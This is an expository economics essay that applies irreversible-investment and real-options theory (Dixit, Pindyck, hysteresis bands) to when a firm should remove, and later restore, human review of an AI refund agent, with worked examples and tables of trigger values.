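# Irreversible Investment in AI Automation and the Slow Return of Human Review

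## Why removing human review can be an irreversible investment

In human review, a person checks what an AI system produces or is about to do, and can stop or correct it before it takes effect. A firm that ends human review saves wages and time, but it also spends money on the change. If it later reverses the decision, it cannot recover most of that money and would have to spend more to bring the reviewers back. Economists have studied such decisions as irreversible investments since the 1970s, mostly for factories, mines and land. The standard treatment is *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Its best-known result is that a firm that cannot recover its outlay, and will know more later, should often wait even when the investment already looks profitable.

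For AI automation, the theory raises two questions. Do unrecoverable costs delay the removal of human review, or can they hasten it? Once review is gone, do they slow its restoration? The first answer is less obvious than it looks, because a firm that expects a rival to remove review first has a reason to hurry (economists call this pre-emption).

### What a firm pays to stop approving, and to start again

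Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to read customers' complaints and propose refunds. An employee approves each refund before it is paid. To drop the approvals, the retailer must first check a large batch of old cases to find out how often the agent errs when nobody corrects it. It must also build automatic limits, such as a ceiling on refunds per customer, persuade its lawyers and auditors, and give the reviewers other jobs or severance pay. The removal cost, *k*, is the sum of these one-off expenses. It excludes the reviewers' wages, which count toward the yearly saving. That saving is what the firm no longer spends on review, minus the cost of the errors that reviewers would have caught.

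Suppose the retailer changes its mind two years later. It must recruit reviewers and teach them the returns policy, rebuild their review screen and queue, and tell customers who have grown used to instant refunds that they will now wait a day. The restoration cost, *l*, covers all of this. If the retailer then dropped the approvals a second time, it would have to pay *k* again. A software company whose engineers approve every change its coding agent makes to a live product would face much the same costs if it removed and later restored those approvals, except that an engineer who knows the product well is harder to replace than a refunds clerk.

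Most of this money is a sunk cost. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) defines a sunk cost as spending that a firm cannot recover even if it goes out of business, and distinguishes it from a fixed cost, which recurs each year until the activity ends. A monthly fee for software that monitors the agent is a fixed cost. The cost of auditing old cases is sunk once the retailer pays it, even if the accounts spread it over ten years. A sunk cost matters a great deal when the firm is deciding whether to pay it, which is the decision the theory addresses, but it should have no bearing on what the firm does afterward.

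Removing human review is irreversible in the sense that the retailer cannot recover the money it spent. It can switch the approvals back on, but that won't refund the investment, and selling the new system wouldn't help much. Pindyck gives the example of a steel mill, which its owner can sell only to another steel company, and which will fetch little in a slump because every steel company is in the same slump. Similarly, if a refund system disappoints one retailer because agents of its type proved unreliable, other retailers are unlikely to want it. In an earlier survey, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) also counted spending on new workers as partly irreversible because of what it costs to hire, train and dismiss them. This applies most strongly to restoring human review, where the firm is paying for little besides new workers.

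### A worked example

Suppose removing human review has a one-time cost of 100, in thousands of dollars for example. Running without review saves 10 this year. From next year it will save either 15 or 5 a year forever, with equal odds, and the retailer will know which by then. The discount rate is 10 percent, so 110 next year is worth 100 today, and a yearly sum that starts next year and never ends is worth ten times that sum today.

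If the retailer removes review now, it pays 100, saves 10 at once, and can expect an average of 10 a year afterwards:

−100 + 10 + (½ × 15 + ½ × 5) ÷ 0.10 = −100 + 10 + 100 = 10

The result is positive, so by the usual net present value rule, under which a firm invests whenever the discounted gains exceed the cost, the retailer should go ahead.

Now let it wait a year. If the saving turns out to be 15, removal at that point is worth −100 + 15 + 150 = 65. If the saving turns out to be 5, removal would be worth −100 + 5 + 50 = −45, so the retailer keeps its reviewers and neither gains nor loses. Half a chance of 65, a year away, is worth this much today:

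½ × 65 ÷ 1.10 = 29.5

Waiting is therefore worth 19.5 more than acting now. This difference is the option value, the value to the retailer of keeping the choice open until it knows more. Pindyck works through the same example at a hundred times the size, for a factory that costs $10,000. The table compares the two plans under each possible outcome next year, with all figures in today's money.

| Plan | Saving rises to 15 | Saving falls to 5 | Average |
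|---|---|---|---|
| Remove review now | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait, and remove only if the saving is 15 | 59.1 | 0 | 29.5 |

The advantage of waiting depends on the cost being sunk. If the retailer could return the new system next year for its full 100, the −40 in the table would become 0.9, and acting now would be worth 30.5 on average, leaving no reason to wait. A smaller removal cost also weakens the case for waiting, and below about 64 the retailer should act at once. At a cost of 100, a retailer following the ordinary rule would remove human review once the chance of good news passed 40 percent, but one that can wait should do so unless that chance is at least nearly 98 percent.

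The calculation uses plain averages, so it describes a firm that is indifferent to risk. Even for such a firm, more uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two possible savings were 18 and 2 instead of 15 and 5, the average would be the same and acting now would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth 44.5.

### Why only the bad outcome counts

In the good-news column, acting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 59.1. A retailer that acts now collects an extra 10 this year but spends its 100 one year earlier, which costs it 9.1. From next year on, it receives 15 a year under either plan. Doubling that to 30 would therefore add 75 to both averages, bringing them to 85 for acting now and 104.5 for waiting, so waiting would still lead by 19.5. Raising the bad outcome from 5 to 9 a year, however, would make acting now the better choice, with an average of 30 against 29.5 for waiting.

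Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). A firm should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will regret committing multiplied by the size of the regret. For the retailer, delay costs 0.9 (the 10 it forgoes less the 9.1 it gains by paying later). If it commits now, it has an even chance of owning a system next year that cost 100 and is worth 55. The regret of 45 is worth 40.9 today, and half of that is 20.5. Because 20.5 exceeds 0.9, the retailer should wait. The difference, allowing for rounding, is the 19.5 found above.

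Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the published version of his paper (1983). Given the current return, willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, showed that the principle holds beyond the two-outcome example, even when profits move up or down a step every period without end, because a firm earns the same profits after good news arrives whether or not it waited. A regulation that reduces only very high profits therefore doesn't change when a firm invests, although it makes the investment less valuable. Because the principle is only about timing, possible good news still helps to decide whether removing review is worth anything at all. But a retailer deciding whether to remove it this year or next can learn a good deal from asking how badly unreviewed refunds could go, and little from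 forecasts of how capable the agents may become.

Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the firm learns something in that time. If the retailer learned nothing and then removed review anyway, the plan would be worth 9.1, less than removing review at once. In the refund case the retailer does learn by waiting, because every proposal that an employee corrects adds to the record of the agent's mistakes. But it would have to remove review to find out how dishonest customers behave once they discover that no person is checking. Pindyck's antitrust paper notes that a firm which can learn only by investing has a reason to invest early.

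### Where the idea came from

The argument began with decisions about land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it when development is permanent and people will later understand the benefits of preservation better. They found that preserving the land has an extra value because it keeps both choices open. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain figure with a single average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The retailer makes this mistake if it stops at the first calculation above, which gives 10.

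In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published as a journal article in 1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel dropped the simplifying assumption that all uncertainty ends after a year. Their example is a canal through the Everglades: the government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal, but not a decision to dig it. In their model, the project's value changes randomly and continuously, and under quite ordinary assumptions it must reach twice the cost before building makes sense. Pindyck's antitrust paper has similar figures. A factory that costs $100 million is worth building only once its value reaches $200 million if that value typically moves by 20 percent a year, or about $272 million if it moves by 30 percent. It is uncertain whether the saving from removing reviewers varies in this way. If agents improve steadily, the saving would have a trend, which would change the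 multiples.

Dixit and Pindyck's book gathered these results and tied them to the pricing of financial options, since a firm that may invest later is like someone who holds the right to buy a share at a set price. Economists still disagree a little about whether the environmental and financial versions measure the same thing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are formally equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that they are distinct though related. In the refund example, the two values are close. For a retailer that has already decided to wait, the information is worth 20.5 (29.5 with it, 9.1 without), while the freedom to wait is worth 19.5 after allowing for the cost of delay.

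### Why the past leaves a mark

Suppose one of two identical retailers removed human review this year while the other waited, and next year the saving falls to 5. The retailer that removed review is still 5 a year better off without reviewers, so it has no reason to rehire them. The one that waited has no reason to dismiss its reviewers, because removing review would cost 100 and be worth only 55. The two retailers face the same prices and use the same agent, but they differ in whether they have human review only because one removed it before the saving fell.

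Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. According to Isaac's *Hysteresis* (1992), the physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word in the nineteenth century for metals that stay altered after brief exposure to a magnetic field. Pindyck's 1990 survey gives the example of foreign companies that began selling in the United States when the dollar was strong and kept selling there after it weakened.

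The cost of restoring review makes the effect stronger. In a worse version of the bad outcome, the retailer loses 5 a year instead of saving 5, because fraud and mistaken refunds now cost more than the reviewers did. Valued as of next year, a permanent loss of 5 a year that starts immediately amounts to 55. If restoring review costs 30, the retailer should pay it and stop the loss. If it costs 60, continuing to lose 5 a year is cheaper, so the retailer leaves review out even though everyone at the firm agrees that removing it was a mistake.

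The cost of restoring review also affects the decision to remove it, because a firm that could not afford to bring reviewers back has more to fear from bad news. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) make the converse point in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, that the option to disinvest raises the incentive to invest. A retailer that keeps a few trained reviewers on other work can restore review cheaply, so it can justify removing review sooner. The example omits a complication that Dixit modelled in 1989. A loss this year may become a saving next year, so a firm that could restore review for 30 may also have reason to wait before doing so.

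## The two triggers: when a firm removes review and when it restores it

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that can enter and leave a market as often as it likes but must pay each time it switches. The price of its product changes unpredictably. Dixit showed that the firm does best by following two trigger prices. It enters when the price rises to the upper one and leaves when the price falls to the lower one. Between the two, it keeps doing what it was already doing.

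For the retailer, entering the market means issuing refunds without human review, and leaving it means bringing the reviewers back. The price *P* becomes the yearly saving in wages and delays from running without review, and the operating cost *w* becomes the expected yearly loss from errors that reviewers would have caught. The savings of 15 and 5 in the earlier refund example were net figures, *P* − *w*. The entry cost is the removal cost *k*, and the exit cost is the restoration cost *l*. The upper price is the removal trigger, the lower price is the restoration trigger, and the range between them is the hysteresis band.

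### The four equations

Dixit's price follows geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which each percentage change is independent of earlier changes. Volatility, σ, measures how large those changes typically are over a year. Dixit also allowed for a trend, but the equations below leave it out, so today's saving is always the best guess of next year's. With a volatility of 30 percent, a saving of $100,000 will be between about $71,000 and $129,000 a year later in roughly two cases out of three.

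The model then asks what each position is worth, compared with keeping human review forever. A retailer that still has its reviewers gets nothing from *P* today, but it owns the right to remove review later. The value of that right is

V₀(P) = B·P^β

where β is a number above 1 that depends on volatility and the interest rate. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, solved Dixit's model in a way that gives this formula an intuitive reading. A dollar that the firm will receive when the saving first climbs from P to some higher level is worth (P ÷ higher level)^β today. At an interest rate of 10 percent and a volatility of 30 percent, β is 2.07, so a dollar due when the saving first rises from 1.00 to 1.77 is worth 31 cents. The constant B contains what the firm will gain at that moment.

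A retailer that has removed review collects *P*, bears *w*, and owns the right to restore review. With an interest rate of ρ, its position is worth

V₁(P) = P/ρ − w/ρ + A·P^(−α)

The first two terms are the value of the savings and the error losses if the firm never restored review. The last term is the value of the right to restore review, which grows as the saving falls. The exponents β and −α are the positive and negative solutions of ½σ²x(x − 1) = ρ. Dixit described the two positions as options on each other, since a firm in either one can pay to switch to the other.

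Four unknowns remain: A, B, the removal trigger P₁ and the restoration trigger P₀. Two conditions at each trigger settle them.

| Condition | At the removal trigger P₁ | At the restoration trigger P₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching | V₁(P₁) − k = V₀(P₁) | V₀(P₀) − l = V₁(P₀) |
| Smooth pasting | V₁′(P₁) = V₀′(P₁) | V₁′(P₀) = V₀′(P₀) |

Value matching means that a firm exactly at a trigger is as well off switching, after paying the cost, as staying put. Smooth pasting means that the two values also change at the same rate there (the dash marks the slope). Suppose the slopes differed, so that the curve for switching crossed the curve for waiting at an angle. A firm at the crossing could then hold off for a moment and switch only if the saving moved the right way, which would earn it more than switching at once. That gain disappears only where the curves touch without crossing. Writing out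 the two formulas gives

P₁/ρ − w/ρ + A·P₁^(−α) − k = B·P₁^β

1/ρ − α·A·P₁^(−α−1) = β·B·P₁^(β−1)

B·P₀^β − l = P₀/ρ − w/ρ + A·P₀^(−α)

β·B·P₀^(β−1) = 1/ρ − α·A·P₀^(−α−1)

No simple formula solves these equations, but a computer can solve them immediately. Sødal reduced them to two equations by writing the firm's value as a function of any pair of triggers and finding the pair that maximizes it.

### Triggers for human review

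Dixit's central example has an operating cost of 1 a year, an entry cost of 4, free exit, an interest rate of 2.5 percent and price volatility of 10 percent. A firm that expected today's price to last forever would use the static triggers, entering above 1.1, which covers the operating cost and the interest on the entry cost, and leaving below 1.0. Dixit's firm waits until the price reaches 1.467 to enter and stays until it falls to 0.766. Although exit is free, the firm accepts losses of nearly a quarter of its operating cost because it would have to pay 4 again to re-enter if the price recovered.

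The next table applies the same equations to the retailer, with an interest rate of 10 percent, a volatility of 30 percent and no trend. Amounts are in multiples of the expected yearly loss from errors, here $100,000, so a removal cost of 1 is $100,000, as in the earlier refund example.

| Removal cost *k* | Restoration cost *l* | Static triggers | Removal trigger | Restoration trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
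| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 and 0.90 | 1.52 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 and 0.90 | 1.77 | 0.59 |

The cost of removing review and the cost of restoring it each affect both triggers. When removal is cheap, raising the restoration cost from nothing to $100,000 lifts the removal trigger from 1.22 to 1.52. When restoration is free, raising the removal cost from $10,000 to $100,000 lowers the restoration trigger from 0.84 to 0.70. In the last row, the retailer won't spend $100,000 until the net saving reaches $77,000 a year, even though it can borrow at 10 percent.

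These figures depend a good deal on volatility. With volatility of 10 percent instead of 30, the triggers in the last row would be 1.34 and 0.74. A trend in the saving matters less, but it moves both triggers in the same direction. If the saving tended to grow by 3 percent a year, the triggers would fall to 1.69 and 0.56, so the retailer would remove review sooner and restore it later.

Suppose a retailer in the last row still has its reviewers when rising wages push the saving from running without them to $130,000 a year. Error losses would take $100,000 of that, leaving a net $30,000 a year on an outlay of $100,000. A firm that expected the saving to stay at that level would remove review. But removing review now is worth $368,000 to the retailer, while keeping the reviewers and deciding later is worth $417,000, so it waits to remove review until the saving reaches $177,000 a year.

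Then the saving falls, perhaps because a new screen would let one reviewer do the work of two. When the saving is $80,000, the retailer loses $20,000 a year by running without review. Restoring review would cost $100,000 and give it a position worth $152,000, a gain of $52,000. Carrying on without review is worth $82,000, because the saving may recover and the retailer can still restore review later if it doesn't. So it carries on until the saving falls to $59,000 and it is losing $41,000 a year. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, offered this as an explanation of why firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses.

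If the saving now rises back to $130,000, the retailer keeps its reviewers, even though it had none when the saving passed $130,000 on its way down from $177,000.

A firm will rarely calculate its triggers exactly, so the cost of a mistake matters. Sødal found that, with low volatility and high switching costs, a firm's value was very sensitive to the entry trigger, while the exit trigger hardly mattered as long as it was fairly low, since exit was rare. With higher volatility, errors in either trigger did less harm. A retailer in the first situation has good reason to study removal more carefully than restoration. However, Sødal measured value before entry, when any exit was far off and heavily discounted. The restoration trigger matters more to a retailer that has already removed review and is losing money.

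### Why small costs leave wide bands

In the first row of the table, removing review costs $10,000 and restoring it costs nothing. The static triggers are $1,000 apart, but the actual band is $39,000 wide.

The band's width comes from a trade-off. With a wide band, the retailer spends longer in the wrong arrangement, and its yearly loss there grows in proportion to how far the saving has moved past the break-even point. With a narrow band, the retailer has to pay for more switches, and their number rises very quickly as the band narrows. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) uses this argument for an investor who pays a fee for every trade. The number of trades is inversely proportional to the square of the band's width, so halving the width means about four times as many trades. The retailer therefore narrows its band only a little when switching becomes cheaper. The width that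 balances the two losses is proportional to the cube root of the switching cost.

Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, developed approximations to explain why even slight irreversibility has large effects. For a small total cost and no trend, the band's width is roughly

(6 · σ² · w² · (k + l))^(1/3)

For the first row this gives 0.38, against an exact 0.39. The cube-root rule implies that a tenfold rise in *k* widens the band 2.15 times. In the table it widens 2.4 times, from 0.39 to 0.92, because a removal cost of $100,000 is too large for the rule to be accurate. A removal cost of only $1,000 would still leave a band about $18,000 wide. In Sødal's examples, for a firm with an operating cost of 20, cutting both switching costs from 144 to 1 likewise narrows the band only by a factor of about nine, from 20.9 to 2.3.

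The two triggers coincide only if the firm can recover its whole outlay. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, examined the full range from no recovery to complete recovery. With complete recovery, the firm compares this year's revenue with this year's cost of capital and switches whenever one overtakes the other, so uncertainty has no effect on its timing. They call this case a fiction. They found that even slightly irreversible investments behave much like completely irreversible ones. A retailer that cuts the cost of removing and restoring review by nine-tenths should therefore still expect to keep a good part of the gap between its two triggers.

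### Lasting and passing changes

All these figures assume that the saving does not tend to return to an earlier level. A higher minimum wage for reviewers would have a lasting effect on the saving, but the overtime they work before Christmas would change it only temporarily. Richard Baldwin's *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) covers a much wider class of random processes than Dixit does. Baldwin confirmed that the band tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but the effect of volatility depends on the process. More persistent shocks narrow the band for firms near the margin and make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave.

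A simple case shows why persistence matters. Suppose each value of the saving lasts for a known time, then gives way to a random new value that doesn't depend on earlier ones. Removing review costs $100,000 and restoring it is free. If each value lasts one year, the band is about $105,000 wide, because the retailer has only a year to recover the cost. If each value lasts ten years, the band shrinks to about $16,000. Here volatility moves the band without changing its width, whereas in Dixit's model more volatility always widens it. A retailer that sees a saving of $150,000 in December should therefore give considerable weight to whether it will last until March.

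Later work has studied prices that drift back toward a long-run level. Tvedt (2022), in *Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separates two of the ways this drift changes the triggers. It changes the variance of prices, and higher variance strengthens hysteresis. It also changes expected future income, because a firm that sees an unusually high price expects it to fall. *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty* compares such prices with Dixit's process and concludes that economists should not substitute one for the other when studying a whole industry's investment. In *Increasing Risk* (2014), prices spread out faster than in Dixit's model, and the range in which the firm does nothing is even wider.

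The lower trigger can lie above the static one when a firm pays for research without knowing whether or when it will succeed (Weeds 1999). Such a firm still waits longer to start than the static rule implies, but it may then abandon the work while expected profits are positive. A firm that removes review as a trial, mainly hoping to discover something, might resemble this case more than Dixit's. Dixit's model seems the better guide for ordinary refunds, where the saving starts on the first day.

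### What the firm would have to pay for again

In Dixit's model, an investment rusts as soon as the firm stops using it, to use Davis and Cairns's phrase, so a firm that leaves and later returns must pay the whole entry cost again. Under this assumption, the cost of removing review slows its restoration. The retailer's first outlay is already sunk, but it hesitates to restore review because it would have to spend the money again to remove review later.

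Much of what a firm spends on automation keeps its value after human review returns. The retailer's ceiling on refunds per customer stays useful, and so does the software that connects the agent to the payment system. But the retailer would have to pay severance again the next time it removed the reviewers. It would probably also need new approval from lawyers and auditors, since they would want to re-examine a system that the firm had just stopped trusting. The record of old cases is only partly reusable, because it loses value as the agent changes.

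The next table divides the same $100,000 in three ways. Restoring review is free in each case, and the other figures are unchanged. The first column of triggers applies to a retailer that has never removed review. The last applies to a retailer that has removed review, restored it and is considering removing it again.

| Share of the $100,000 that survives restoration | First removal | Restoration | Later removals |
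|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.57 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| All | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Surviving expenditure delays the first removal of review almost as much as expenditure that the firm forfeits. Once the retailer has paid for the pipeline, however, it has no reason to delay restoration. In the bottom row the hysteresis band closes completely, and the retailer brings its reviewers back as soon as the saving falls below the error losses. The earlier spending does still make it easier to remove review again. At a saving of 1.2, this retailer runs without review, while one that never built the pipeline keeps its reviewers because it would still have to pay for the change.

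A large automation budget is therefore poor evidence that a firm will be slow to restore human review. An observer would need to know how much of the budget the firm would have to spend again, and above all what restoration itself costs. If restoring review costs $100,000 and all the pipeline spending survives, the restoration trigger is 0.63. If the firm forfeits the full $100,000 of pipeline spending as well, the trigger is 0.59, which is hardly different. (A firm that spends in stages has a further choice, since it can learn from one stage before paying for the next.)

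Some idle investments survive only if their owner pays to maintain them. Davis and Cairns note that in other models, including one in Dixit and Pindyck's book, an owner can mothball an idle plant and reopen it later. The retailer could similarly pay a yearly fee to keep the unreviewed pipeline tested and approved while its staff approved refunds.

### When the errors drop out of sight

Dixit's firm always knows its product's price and has a constant operating cost. The retailer can see most of *P* on its payroll, but *w*, the expected loss from uncaught errors, changes as the agent is updated and as customers discover what it will accept. *Hysteresis Models of Investment with Multiple Uncertainties and Exchange Rate Risk* (Martzoukos, 2001) extends the model to firms whose revenues and costs both fluctuate. If the switching costs rise and fall with *w*, the firm only needs to track the ratio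 of *P* to *w*. The relevant volatility is then the ratio's, which is lower when *P* and *w* tend to move together. If each has a volatility of 30 percent and their correlation is 0.8, as might happen when both grow with the number of refunds, the ratio's volatility is about 19 percent, compared with 42 percent if they are uncorrelated.

To follow that ratio, the retailer has to know *w*. While employees approve every refund, their corrections give it information about the agent's errors. Removing review ends that record just when error losses begin to matter most. The retailer then compares a current saving with an estimate of error losses that may be two years old. Suppose the saving is $100,000, both switching costs are $100,000, and error losses have risen permanently. The retailer should restore review once those losses reach about $156,000 a year, but if it still relies on an old estimate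 of $90,000, its accounts will show a surplus even after losses pass that point.

The retailer will still learn of some errors from complaints, but those errors aren't representative. Customers will complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but probably not when it pays them $80 too much. Complaints may therefore hold steady while losses grow, and the retailer could miss the restoration trigger. Complaints may also jump after one widely shared mistake when losses haven't changed, and the retailer might bring reviewers back too early.

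Mathematicians have studied how firms switch between operating modes with incomplete information. *A Brownian optimal switching problem under incomplete information* (2015) models a manager who opens and closes a production facility while seeing only a noisy signal of the underlying state, and who decides using the probabilities the signal implies. *Conditional Reflected Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Two Barriers* (2026) treats stopping and resuming production under partial information more generally. In both papers, the flow of information is the same whether the facility is open or closed. Human review differs because the signal a firm receives depends largely on whether review is in place.

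*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) models this difficulty. An AI system proposes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score, and the firm learns whether a decision was wrong only if an expert audits it. The simplest method in the paper audits every decision that scores below a threshold, audits each of the others with a small fixed probability, and adjusts the threshold according to the errors the experts find.

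Suppose the firm spot-checks 2 percent of the high-scoring decisions and wants no more than 10 percent of all errors to escape. Each error found in a spot check represents about fifty errors, most of them unseen, so it raises the threshold 440 times as much as an error caught in routine auditing lowers it. In effect, the method restores review gradually, whenever spot checks find errors.

Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors that escape will differ from the target by at most

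(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n

where γ is the spot-check probability, η sets how far the threshold moves at each step, and *n* is the expected number of errors. The proof needs no assumption about how the errors arise, so it holds even if the agent gets worse or customers adapt to it. With 1,000 errors, η at 0.1 and spot checks on 2 percent, the difference is at most 6 percentage points. If the firm checked only one in a thousand, the limit would exceed 100 points and promise nothing. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) takes a similar approach to the labelling of cell types, where it uses randomly chosen expert reviews to control an error rate that nobody would otherwise observe.

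For the retailer, even a crude spot check would help. Suppose it pays 100,000 refunds a year and the agent gets 1,000 of them wrong, at an average cost of $100 each. An employee who checks a random 2 percent of refunds will find about 20 errors. If losses rise to $156,000, the level at which the retailer should restore review, and the average cost stays the same, the employee will find about 31. Chance typically shifts such counts by four or five, so a year of checks would usually reveal the change but sometimes miss it, while checking 10 percent would show it clearly.

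Spot checks depend on reviewers' ability to detect errors. Gibbs and colleagues assume that an auditor always recognises an error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does not make this assumption. If a firm doesn't know how reliable its reviewers are, one human judgment per output generally cannot establish the AI system's accuracy, so the firm needs repeated judgments or an expert to settle disagreements. Reviewers who seldom practise may also get worse at detecting errors, a danger that Gan and Gan (2026) model in detail in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

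A retailer that expects to be unable to track its errors after removing review should consider this beforehand, because the right to restore review is worth little to a firm that will not know when to use it. In the extreme case, where the retailer would never restore review, the removal trigger for a cost of $100,000 rises to 2.13, compared with 1.77 for a retailer that can see its error losses and would pay $100,000 to bring reviewers back. Keeping a small random check can therefore justify removing review from the remaining refunds sooner. It also keeps a few trained reviewers at work, which makes restoration cheaper.

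## Theory: when sunk costs delay the first cut and when they hasten it

A retailer that has never removed human review has not yet paid any of the costs of removing or restoring it. If it foresees both costs, each raises its threshold for removing review, so sunk costs delay the first cut in oversight.

The prediction depends on several conditions in Dixit's model. The retailer has spent nothing yet and has counted everything it will have to pay. It can remove review next year on the same terms as today, the change takes effect at once, and the retailer keeps getting new information while it waits. It also has no rivals. When one of these conditions fails, the delay usually shrinks, and sometimes the retailer should hurry.

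### Money spent while the reviewers are still there

Suppose the retailer spent $90,000 of its $100,000 on auditing old cases and building refund limits while employees still approved every refund. Only $10,000 remains to be paid, perhaps for severance and a final legal opinion. If restoring human review is free and the retailer would not have to repeat the earlier work to remove it again, the removal trigger falls from $162,000 a year to $122,000. With a saving of $140,000 a year, the retailer now goes ahead, although it would have waited before spending the $90,000. If it would have to repeat that work after a restoration, the trigger falls only to $133,000.

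The retailer rightly ignores the $90,000 and compares the remaining $10,000 with what it expects to gain, so it is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

A retailer that planned both stages in advance, and could complete them quickly, would wait until the saving reached about $157,000 and then pay for both at once. Staging brings the cut forward only if the preparation is slow or is worth having for other reasons. For example, refund limits reduce fraud even when employees approve each refund, and an audit of old cases helps to train new reviewers. A firm can therefore come close to removing review through a series of purchases that were each worthwhile with the reviewers still in place.

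### Deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) treats preparation as a separate choice. A firm can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait a year. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investor in AI and business software, and discloses that Omega may hold investments in the area. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

In the model, a firm's yearly surplus is its own capability, *c*, multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. Today's best available quality is q₀. Next year's, Q, is uncertain, with an average of q̄. Deployment has a sunk cost of I. An installed system absorbs only a share *s* of any later improvement unless the firm pays for a new installation. Deploying raises the firm's capability by *d*, while a pilot costs *p* and raises capability by *g*. With δ as the discount factor and E for an average over the possible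 values of Q, the three choices are worth

Deploy: c·q₀ − I + δ(c + d)[q₀ + s(q̄ − q₀)]

Pilot: −p + δ·E[max((c + g)Q − I, 0)]

Wait: δ·E[max(cQ − I, 0)]

A firm that pilots or waits can decline to deploy next year if Q disappoints, so a wider range of possible values of Q makes piloting and waiting more attractive. The value of deploying now depends only on the average value of Q. Faster expected progress can make deploying now relatively less attractive, because a firm that does so benefits only to the extent that its system can incorporate the improvement.

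For the retailer, deploying would mean removing human review. In a pilot, the agent could propose refunds for employees to approve. The share *s* would be low if lawyers and auditors wanted a new audit whenever the retailer changed the model behind the agent.

The next table gives Tewari's results for a deployment cost of 2, a pilot cost of 0.12 and a current quality of 1.

| Average quality next year | Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
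|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Tewari calls *s* the system's modularity and derives the level above which a firm should deploy at once:

s* = (V − D₀) ÷ [δ(c + d)(q̄ − q₀)]

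Here V is the value of piloting or waiting, whichever is greater, and D₀ is the value of deploying a system that absorbs no improvement. With the table's figures, the threshold is 0.66 if next year's average quality is 1.4, 0.48 if it is 1.8, and 0.73 if it is 2.4. Moderate progress favours early deployment because a modular system can absorb some of the improvement, but very fast progress favours the pilot because it leaves the firm free to install next year's technology.

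A pilot delays the first cut by a year but makes it more likely afterwards. In these examples, a firm that ran a pilot will deploy if quality reaches 1.67, while a firm that only waited will deploy only if it reaches 2.5.

Tewari does not model strategic competition, but notes that a firm could subtract a fixed penalty for delay from the values of piloting and waiting. In the fourth row of the table, the firm should skip the pilot only if that penalty exceeds 0.71, over a third of the deployment cost. The model also cannot represent restoration, because a deployed system always earns something, so no firm would want to switch it off.

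### Restoration costs that nobody counted

Suppose removing review costs $10,000 and restoring it costs $100,000, but the retailer assumes restoration is free. It removes review when the saving reaches $122,000, although it should have waited for $152,000, and it plans to bring the reviewers back if the saving drops to $84,000. When that happens, it discovers what recruitment and training cost. It should then wait until the saving falls to $62,000, so the restoration cost delays the reversal even though it did not delay the cut.

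Because the saving has no trend in this example, there is about a one-in-three chance that, after the premature cut at $122,000, it will fall to $62,000 before it reaches $152,000. In those cases, a retailer that knew the true cost would have kept its reviewers throughout.

The mistake costs the retailer little. At a saving of $122,000, keeping the reviewers and deciding later is worth $416,000, while removing review at once is worth $395,000. The expected loss of $21,000 is 5 percent of the value of waiting, which gives the retailer little reason to pay for a careful study of restoration. The error is also easy to make, because on the day of the decision the trained reviewers are still on the payroll and nobody has a recent bill for replacing them.

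### Acting later and undoing the decision

The restoration cost matters because it reduces the value of being able to change course. Abel and colleagues separated that ability from the ability to invest later. A firm that invests now gives up the option of doing so later, perhaps on better information, and gains the option of reversing the investment. It should invest now if

value of the expected returns ≥ cost + option given up − option gained

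The expected returns here are those the firm would earn if it never changed course. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, stress that the value of waiting comes from the chance to invest later, a point much of the literature had obscured. Irreversibility only removes the option to undo the investment, which would have offset that value. A firm that must decide now or never therefore has no reason to delay, even if the result is permanent.

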